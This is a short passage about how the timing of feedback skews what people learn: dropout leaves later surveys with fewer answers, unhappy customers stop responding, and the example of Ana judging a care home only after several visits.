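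Later answers are also scarcer because people drop out, as most did before the last survey of the six-month social media experiment. Someone who regrets a purchase may have stopped using the site that sold it, so a developer who hears only from the remaining customers will overestimate how satisfied customers are. The most useful time to ask Ana about a care home would be after she has visited her father there several times and read what the inspectors wrote, though by then her answer could help the next family more than her own.
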